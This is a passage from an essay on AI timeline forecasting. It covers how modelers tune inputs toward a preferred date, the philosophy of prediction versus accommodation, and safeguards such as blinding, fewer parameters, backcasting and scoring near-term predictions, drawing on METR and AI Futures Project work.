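How a reader should use that date depends on what they have already heard. Someone who knows nothing else should accept 2035. But if someone has already adopted the author's 2030 and averages it with the model's 2035, they get mid-2032, which gives the author's intuition three quarters of the weight. Tuning can therefore make a date more accurate but worse as evidence. Lifland avoided this problem by publishing his own forecast separately from the model's, which lets readers combine the two themselves.

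How much weight the intuition deserves depends on who holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, the philosopher Eric Barnes treats the probabilities that other scientists publish as evidence, weighted by those scientists' credibility. A successful prediction also supports the background beliefs that led to it. The critic who trusted the *AI 2027* team's intuitions more than its formulas reasoned similarly, from the forecasters' record.

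Intuition also helps authors find mistakes. Suppose 30% of first drafts contain a serious error, drafts with such an error give an absurd date half the time, and sound drafts do so 2% of the time. A draft with an absurd date then has a 91% chance of containing a serious error, so the author should look for one. A draft with a reasonable date still has an 18% chance. Half of the drafts with serious errors give reasonable dates, so an author who checks only surprising results will miss them.

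A date also has to be more than unwelcome to count as "absurd". An author who only leans towards 2035 has weak grounds for treating 2060 as a sign of error.

Astronomers faced this problem in 1919, when Arthur Eddington and his colleagues tested Einstein's prediction that the sun would bend starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. Two sets of results supported the prediction and a third appeared to refute it. The team discarded the third because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends the decision because the evidence about the mirror was a good test of whether the result was reliable. Another philosopher, Hudson, replies that there were legitimate grounds to question whether the third result was unreliable. Both are arguing about whether the mirror spoiled the result. Modelers should likewise judge a correction by whether it fixes a real error, such as the one titotal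 found in the research-speedup formula, regardless of which way it moves the date.

### Fitting the data and fitting a belief

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether evidence can support a theory that someone built to fit it. They call fitting a theory to known evidence accommodation, as opposed to prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Patrick Maher in which two people name the same sequence of 100 coin tosses. One names it in advance and gets the first 99 right. The other watches 99 tosses, repeats them and adds a guess for the last. Almost everyone would trust the first person about the hundredth toss. The chance of guessing 99 in a row by luck is about 1 in 6 × 10^29, so that person must have some reliable method.

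Marc Lange changed the example so that the first 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. It then hardly matters who predicted them, because anyone can see the pattern. Timeline models contain some inputs that follow a visible pattern and some that don't. If hardware prices have fallen steadily for decades, readers can judge the trend without knowing when the author first looked at it. There is no such pattern for checking a guess about which time horizon would be long enough to replace a company's programmers, so it matters more how the author arrived at that number.

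Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a problem only when the method fails to guard against overfitting. In their example, Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all of it. Readers who can score both theories for fit and simplicity don't need to know who predicted what. But if they can't see the theories or how the two scientists built them, Penny's success is a reason to expect her theory to score better.

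The score they have in mind is the Akaike information criterion:

score = log(probability of the data on the model's best-fitting curve) − number of adjustable parameters

With natural logarithms, an extra parameter improves the score only if it makes the data at least 2.7 times as probable. The score wouldn't have settled the argument about *AI 2027*, because the two curves that titotal fitted to METR's record would score about the same. Most inputs to timeline models also come from judgment rather than a fit, so there is often no score to compute. Readers are therefore closer to the case in which the model's history matters.

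Climate scientists have a similar dispute. They often calibrate a model by adjusting an uncertain quantity until the model matches past temperatures. Many of them say those temperatures then can't count in the model's favor, but Steele and Werndl disagree. Calibration compares versions of a model, each with a different value for the uncertain quantity, by how probable each makes the data. To compare two models, you average that probability over each model's versions, weighted by how plausible each version was beforehand. The same data can therefore set a parameter and favor one model over another without being counted twice.

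Made-up numbers for two curves show how this works. All the versions of each curve start out equally plausible:

| Exponential: doubling time | Probability of the data | Superexponential: each doubling shorter by | Probability of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.02 | 5% | 0.12 |
| 7 months | 0.10 | 10% | 0.06 |
| 10 months | 0.03 | 15% | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.05 | Average | 0.07 |

The 7-month curve fits the data best among the exponential curves, and the 5% curve fits best among the superexponential ones. Superexponential growth as a whole also fits better than exponential growth, by 0.07 to 0.05, a ratio of 1.4. If a modeler drops the 10% and 15% versions after looking at the data, and then compares the remaining 0.12 with the exponential average, the ratio rises to 2.4. The modeler has then used the same data to choose the version and to test it, which is the detective's mistake.

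Steele and Werndl judge the calibration in a 2002 study by Harvey and Kaufmann to be legitimate. The study compared climate models that included both natural and human influences with models that included only human ones. All the versions that best matched past temperatures included both. Harvey and Kaufmann also used those temperatures to narrow their estimate of the cooling from aerosols, small particles in the air, to the weaker half of their initial range.

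Steele and Werndl, in their later paper *Model-selection theory* (2018), call the rule against using data twice too crude. They do accept, in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016), that cross-validation, fitting a model to some of the data and testing it on the rest, preserves part of the case for keeping data separate.

This defense doesn't extend to a modeler who calibrates to a belief, as an example from Mayo shows. A teacher computes the average test score of a class and then states that number as the average. The statement was bound to fit the scores, whatever they were. But it wasn't bound to fit them whether or not it was true, since different scores would have led the teacher to state a different average.

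Two modelers might both choose a doubling time of 4.5 months, one because METR measured it and the other because it makes the model give 2030. If METR had measured nine months, the first would have chosen nine and the second would still have chosen 4.5, so only the first modeler's choice depends on how fast AI is improving. The second modeler's belief in 2030 may also come from data, such as METR's earlier results. The model's forecast then reflects some of that data, but a reader who has already seen those results shouldn't count them again.

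Even proper calibration may not help us predict the future. Steele and Werndl point out that if future values don't depend on past ones, every version of a model makes the past data equally probable, so the data give us no reason to prefer one version over another. Some climate scientists think this could be true of a much warmer climate, because nobody has observed the climate in that state. Forecasters who extend METR's trend from tasks that take minutes and hours to tasks that take months and years are assuming that future AI progress does depend on past progress.

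They also discuss the hypothesis that none of the available models is right. Testing a model against that hypothesis requires knowing how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true, which is hard to estimate when nobody has specified an alternative theory. This helps explain why Cotra and Lin had so little evidence for deciding how much weight to give "none of these".

### The same argument in climate economics

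The closest parallel to the dispute about AI timelines is the one about the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Economists estimate it with integrated assessment models, which combine a climate model with an economic model. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Robert Pindyck (2015) calls these models "close to useless" for choosing policy, because a modeler can get almost any answer and so make a personal opinion look scientific.

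Pindyck's main example is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future dollar counts than a present one. William Nordhaus used a fairly high rate and got a cost of $11 a ton, while Nicholas Stern used a low one and reached policies that imply more than $200. At 5% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as about $8 today, while at 1% it counts as $370. The discount rate dominates the answer because the model applies it again every year, which is also why algorithmic progress dominated Cotra's date. Pindyck concludes that anyone who has chosen a discount rate hardly needs the model.

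Pindyck also rejects the usual remedy of giving each uncertain input a probability distribution and running thousands of simulations, because nobody knows the right distributions, or even the right formula for how warming reduces economic output. Nordhaus used a formula with a squared term, and Pindyck asks what happens if the term is cubed. If both formulas have only that term and give a 3% loss at 3°C of warming, the squared version gives a 14% loss at 7°C and the cubed version gives 28%. The choice between exponential and superexponential growth in AI timeline models poses the same problem.

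Defenders of the models reply that experts who refuse to use a model still have one in their heads, and that it is better to write it down. Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, add that if the US government replaced its models with a panel of experts, nobody could reproduce the panel's answer, and officials would probably choose its members to balance opposing views. Researchers also learned which inputs most needed further study when a government group ran three of the models 150,000 times for each of three discount rates. Those inputs were the discount rate, the damage formula and the amount of warming from a doubling of greenhouse gases.

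Metcalf and Stock also disagree with Pindyck on a factual point. He says the choice of model makes little difference compared with the discount rate, but they find the differences between the three models "particularly striking" and count them among the main reasons that the estimates vary.

Despite his criticism of models, Pindyck proposes using a simple one. He would ask experts for the probabilities of a few catastrophes and put them into a calculation that anyone can follow. In his illustration, there is a 20% chance of losing 10% of GDP, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing 50%, which gives an expected loss of 7.5%. The inputs are still judgments, but readers are unlikely to mistake the result for a measurement. His complaint therefore applies more to a large simulation with dozens of inputs than to the one-line timeline formula, even if both contain the same guess.

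It also applies to some inputs more than others. Measurement can't settle the ethical part of economists' disagreement about the discount rate, but Epoch AI could measure the algorithmic progress that Cotra had to guess. The time horizon needed for an automated coder is more like Pindyck's damage formula, because nobody has data from the range where the model uses it.

### Does splitting a question into parts help?

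Timeline models rest on the idea that people estimate better when they break a hard question into easier ones. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested this in *Judgmental Decomposition* by asking 280 people to estimate ten quantities, mostly facts about the United States. Some guessed each answer directly, and others estimated its parts, which were then multiplied together. The table gives the average error as a ratio, so 2 means the estimate was twice or half the true value.

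| Quantity | Direct guess | Built from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Men's pants made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
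| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting the question greatly improved estimates of three of the six very large numbers. It worsened estimates of three of the four small ones, though only the result for Argentine immigrants was clearly more than chance. There, people disagreed about each part as much as they did about the total, and their errors didn't cancel out. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend splitting a question only when the answer is very uncertain, and preferably into parts that avoid huge, unfamiliar numbers.

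Timeline models meet the first condition but not the second. The number of years until transformative AI is an ordinary number, and the models replace it with quantities like 10^34 FLOP, which nobody has an intuition for. The logarithm in the formula partly offsets this by shrinking the effect of an error in the compute requirement. But the experiment tested facts that people could have looked up, so it is weak evidence about forecasts of a new technology.

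There is little evidence on whether splitting a forecast into parts makes it more accurate. The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that researchers had rarely compared split forecasts with a control group. Splitting did help in two studies where people extended a series of past figures, for example by estimating the trend and the seasonal swings separately. But the reviewers warned that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole or when making so many judgments tires the forecaster. They also wrote that some proposals for splitting questions rested on "an act of faith", while others rested on the fact that splitting leaves a record of the reasoning. Such a record is useful in a model meant to explain its author's judgment, whether or not it makes the date more accurate.

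Splitting an estimate into parts works best when the errors in the parts are independent, so that some of them cancel. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review of the method, warns that multiplying parts together is especially sensitive to correlated errors. Tuning creates such errors because the author adjusts every input to move the result towards the same date. If six inputs are each off by 20%, their product is about 12% too low when three are too high and three too low, but about three times the true value when tuning has pushed all six up.

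## Building a model with less room for tuning

Most protection against tuning has to be in place before the builder sees the date the model produces. Once the builder has pushed several inputs in the same direction, it is hard to tell those changes from honest judgment.

### Write the forecast down first

Before starting on a model, its builder can spend an hour writing down a median and a range, then give them to a colleague to hold until the model is finished. Readers can then compare the model's date with the builder's earlier belief, though the builder could still tune the model. Kokotajlo and Lifland have dated forecasts going back to 2018. People still argue over Cotra's 2020 forecast partly because no comparable record exists for it. Keeping the early forecast private until the end also means the builder has no public position to defend while choosing inputs.

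The note should say exactly what the forecast is about. In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* disclosed that the AI Futures Project had never settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. The project's supplementary material implied that they did, but some forecasters had assumed that they didn't. The project now forecasts what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so some of the difference between an old median and a new one may come from a change in the question.

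### Hide the date while setting the inputs

Physicists have long worried that researchers stop looking for errors once a result looks right. *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005) describes an early remedy. In the 1930s Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, using a calculation that depended on an angle in his apparatus. He had the machinist set the angle only roughly and didn't measure it exactly until he had finished the rest of the analysis, so he couldn't steer towards the expected value. Modern teams often have a computer add a secret number to the result and remove it after they have settled every correction. *Hide results to seek the truth* (MacCoun and Perlmutter, 2015) urged other sciences to adopt such methods.

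A timeline modeler could do the same by having a colleague add a secret number between −20 and 20 to every date the program prints. A modeler who expects 2035 and sees 2051 would know only that the real output is between 2031 and 2071. The modeler would fix whatever seems wrong, freeze the model, remove the offset and publish the result.

The offset hides the date, but modelers can still see whether a change moves it earlier or later. Lifland partly addressed this problem in the newer model by judging the difficulty of longer tasks before he saw what curve his estimates implied. But as he explained on AXRP, the curve couldn't match all his estimates exactly, so he still had to decide which mismatches to accept, though someone else could have done this fitting.

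He was less strict with the uplift model and saw its results before he set its inputs. A program that prints no date until the inputs are final would have prevented this.

Blinding has a drawback, because an absurd date is a useful sign of a mistake, and a 20-year offset hides all but the most extreme ones. The builder can recover most of that warning by printing other outputs, such as the model's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research today, which is where the bug in the 2025 forecast showed up. If the builder finds another error after removing the offset, they should fix it and publish the dates from before and after the fix.

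### Give the inputs to different people

The *AI 2027* forecast showed more clearly than most how much its results depended on the choice of forecaster. In its benchmarks-and-gaps model, the three sets of inputs gave medians ranging from 2027 (Jurkovic) to 2032 (FutureSearch), a difference of about five years.

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) tried the same idea on ordinary data analysis. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, they gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89, slightly lower odds of a red card for players with darker skin, to 2.93, almost triple the odds.

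Those teams also chose their own statistical methods. The *AI 2027* forecasters put different numbers into shared formulas, so the five-year gap doesn't include any disagreement about the formulas. A bug in the shared code would also affect everyone's date. A fuller test would give several teams the same data on time horizons, spending and hardware prices, and ask each to build its own model. This would be expensive, and most of the people qualified to do it already know one another's forecasts.

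Forecasters can also lose their independence by deferring to each other, even when deferring is sensible. Kokotajlo calculated from surveys of Anthropic's staff that coding uplift minus one was doubling about every 3.5 months. He entered 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In the simple uplift model, that choice moves the automated coder from about 15 months away to about 21. Deferring may well have improved his estimate, but it also made his input partly Lifland's, so agreement between their two forecasts is weaker evidence. Forecasters can avoid this by recording their inputs before they talk, then publishing both the original and revised versions.

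### Use fewer parameters

METR's original exponential trend has two numbers that a builder can tune, a starting horizon and a doubling time. A reader can check both in a few minutes.

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa tries to keep that advantage in a model that includes AI's help with research. Kwa based it on the AI Futures Model but cut the parameters from 33 to 8. With three values for each parameter, 33 parameters give more than five quadrillion combinations, while 8 give 6,561, few enough for a laptop to run and a reviewer to inspect.

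One objection to simpler models is that leaving out a factor is also a choice. A model with no term for AI's contribution to research gives the same date as one that includes the term and sets it to zero. A builder can omit that contribution to get a later date, or omit the coming slowdown in investment to get an earlier one, and defend either choice as keeping the model simple.

Kwa partly addresses this by choosing conservative assumptions. The AI Futures Model's fast scenarios, which reach superintelligence by about mid-2031, depend on AI that fully automates coding and has better research taste than any human. Kwa's model relies on neither, and it reaches more than 99% automation of AI research in late 2032. In most of its runs, research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035. Someone who doubts the fast scenarios can therefore still learn from Kwa's model. The result would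 be much harder to interpret if some of the model's omissions made the date earlier and others made it later.

Anyone who builds a small model should list what it leaves out and whether each omission makes the forecast date earlier or later, ideally before running it. They can then add the factors back one at a time to see which ones matter. Kwa's model can't independently confirm the AI Futures Model, because he derived his model from it, but it can show how much of the forecast remains without the most disputed parts.

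### Test the model on data it hasn't used

A backcast exposed the bug in the 2025 forecast, but only after publication. Model builders can run a backcast before publishing, and can make the test stricter by fitting the model to part of the historical data and predicting the rest.

Suppose a forecaster had used only data up to o3, which had a 50% time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, to predict the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten months later. METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of roughly 12 hours.

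| Curve | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's long-run exponential, doubling every 207 days | 5 hours |
| Exponential at the pace since 2024, doubling every 3.5 months | 12.5 hours |
| Superexponential, first doubling 4.5 months, each 10% shorter | 9 hours |

The long-run exponential matches the new data poorly, although the comparison is rough because METR had revised its tasks in the meantime. The other two curves fall well within METR's margin of error. Yet at the start of 2029, the superexponential curve reaches infinity, while the fast exponential is at about seven years of human work. Ten months of new data provided a lot of evidence about the current growth rate but almost none about whether growth will be superexponential.

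That supports Lifland's unease about fitting the superexponential parameter to past data, which he told AXRP felt "a bit cheating". A reasonable compromise is to estimate today's growth rate from past data and label the later acceleration as judgment.

Holding back old data is also a weaker check than it seems, because the builder has usually seen the data. Someone who fits a curve to data up to 2024 and "predicts" 2025 already knows roughly how 2025 went, and may have chosen the curve with that in mind.

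### Let readers change the inputs

The AI Futures Project's website lets visitors change the model's inputs, switch between methods and load each forecaster's settings, so a critic can find out in minutes whether a date depends on one doubtful number. In earlier tests of this kind, a Reddit user revealed a flaw in the 2025 forecast by setting the starting horizon to an absurd 15 nanoseconds, and Crox showed how much the growth rates mattered in Davidson's model by modifying it.

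Sliders let people change only the inputs, not the formula, so the builder also needs to publish the code. Visitors can also use them to tune the model to whatever date they like, and a screenshot of that result looks as authoritative as one made with the builder's own settings.

### Replace guesses with measurements

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project tried to make its model depend less on its most doubtful input, the time horizon an automated coder would need. It added coding uplift and company revenue as other ways to estimate how much effective compute the automated coder requires. Each forecaster then chose weights for the three methods, and the group gave uplift the most weight.

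The threshold is clearer for uplift than for time horizons. Kokotajlo set it at 20 and the full model implies 32, a difference of only three and a half months if uplift doubles every five months. The horizons that Lifland and Jurkovic required in 2025 were 28 months apart on an exponential curve. The most uncertain input is now today's uplift, where the evidence still allows dates 31 months apart. That leaves a lot of room for tuning, but researchers can at least try to measure present uplift, which they can't do for the abilities a future AI will need.

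The revenue method compares the leading AI company's annualized revenue with its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and scores are rising by 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow, so they used a median of five to seven times a year instead of ten. They also had to guess a company's revenue when it first has an automated coder. Although the past trend is measured, the slowdown and this revenue level are both judgments.

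The dates moved by about half a year:

| Forecaster | Automated coder median, April 2026 | August 2026 | 10th to 90th percentile, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | None published | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

All three methods gave similar dates. This struck Kokotajlo because he had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, and it made him slightly more confident. The agreement deserves only a little weight because the same people set the inputs for every method, they already knew the time-horizon method's result, and all three methods use the same projections of effective compute. An error in those projections would move all three dates together.

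### Why uplift is hard to measure

The best way to measure uplift is to have programmers do some tasks with AI and some without. METR tried this, but people who expect AI to help them a lot don't want to work without it, so the volunteers tend to be those who benefit least. Daniel Filan, who worked at METR when he interviewed Lifland, said this meant METR couldn't really measure uplift anymore. METR has also tried to estimate uplift from 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff working with Claude Code.

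The alternative is to ask people how much AI speeds up their work. In October 2026, informal polls at Anthropic put the speedup from its latest model at 12 times. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that these answers can't be right, because if AI made each researcher even seven times faster, Anthropic should be more willing to lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, the median respondent would give up 40% of headcount to keep the latest AI. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

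Part of that gap comes from the questions. OpenAI's survey compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so 1.3 understates AI's total effect. Tadepalli also suspects that asking for a multiple invites large answers, since people who say "12 times" might not say they were 1,100% more productive.

If we treat both figures as coding uplift and put them into the simple model with Kokotajlo's other inputs, an uplift of 12 gives an automated coder in 4 months and an uplift of 1.3 gives one in 30 months. A model builder who wants a particular date can find a survey to support it. Measurement reduces the room for tuning only if the builder chooses the measure before seeing the result.

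### When a benchmark runs out

METR's time horizons are hard to estimate for the best AI systems because those systems fail so few of its tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, going from the bottom of that range to the top takes more than a year.

The horizon also depends on which tasks the tester picks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks. The post's author had expected a factor of about four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon seems to be two or three times shorter than on METR's. These estimates put the horizon on easily checked tasks at 40 to 60 times the horizon on the randomly chosen ones, a difference of nearly two years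 of progress at the same doubling time. Someone has to judge which kind of task better resembles the work of an AI company's programmers, because the data don't show this.

### Score the model before the date arrives

If a model also predicts nearer-term events, people can test it before transformative AI arrives. This is the hardest safeguard to get around, because the builder can't tune a model to data that don't exist yet.

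Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 that 421 people had made in a survey, in an analysis written with the AI Futures Project. Some of them also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
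| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The forecasters did well on most benchmarks and badly on revenue, which grew almost fivefold in a year. People who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later. Forecasters can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about what those scores mean for when transformative AI will arrive. Accurate benchmark forecasts are therefore poor evidence for anyone's timeline, and someone building a timeline model needs to find intermediate predictions on which rival models differ.

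A precise prediction can also be hard to score. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting on January 14, 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she thought this was much too conservative. She was probably right, but METR's interval for Opus 4.6 alone already stretched from below her 20th percentile to above her 80th.

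The scoring rule also leaves room for judgment. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged over categories of prediction, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator. In August the group put the pace at 70% to 90%, after adding new data and dropping some older predictions. The group converts a pace into a date by dividing the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 by that pace, so 58% gives an automated coder in spring 2028 and 84% gives one in spring 2027. The forecasters could have avoided this need for judgment by publishing the averaging rule with the scenario.

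### A prediction that failed within three months

A much tougher test of the AI Futures Model soon followed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from these figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

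The forecasters accepted that the model had been wrong and moved their dates. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months later, all the forecasters expected it in 2027. That is a large change in so short a time, and it followed a result from outside the group that was very unlikely under the model.

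The evidence for the new dates is weaker than the evidence that the old model failed. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, though several draw on Anthropic's own reports. The group also kept only the runs of the August model that matched the 1.7 speedup, and these gave a median of February 2027. That calculation is right if the model is sound and the true inputs were simply unlikely ones. But such a large surprise is also evidence that the formulas are wrong, in which case those runs may have matched for the wrong reasons. The group looked for an explanation of the error and reached no strong conclusion.

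Outsiders can't fully check the measurement either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated the acceleration on Anthropic's benchmark index at 1.9, but other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4.

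Tadepalli accepts that progress has sped up but disputes the cause. METR found that faster growth in training computation wasn't a big part of the explanation, but it didn't rule out growth in computation for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computation for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that doubling the usual growth rate of experimental computation would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast, and that the labor uplift implied by OpenAI's survey would multiply this by another 1.10 to 1.12. The combined speedup of about 1.4 is below METR's central estimate but within the range of 1.3 to 3 that wouldn't have surprised METR.

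If Tadepalli is right, AI's contribution is far below 1.7, and the August model may not have failed. The model made a definite prediction about how much AI would speed up progress, but nobody had agreed beforehand on how to separate AI's contribution from that of extra computing power.
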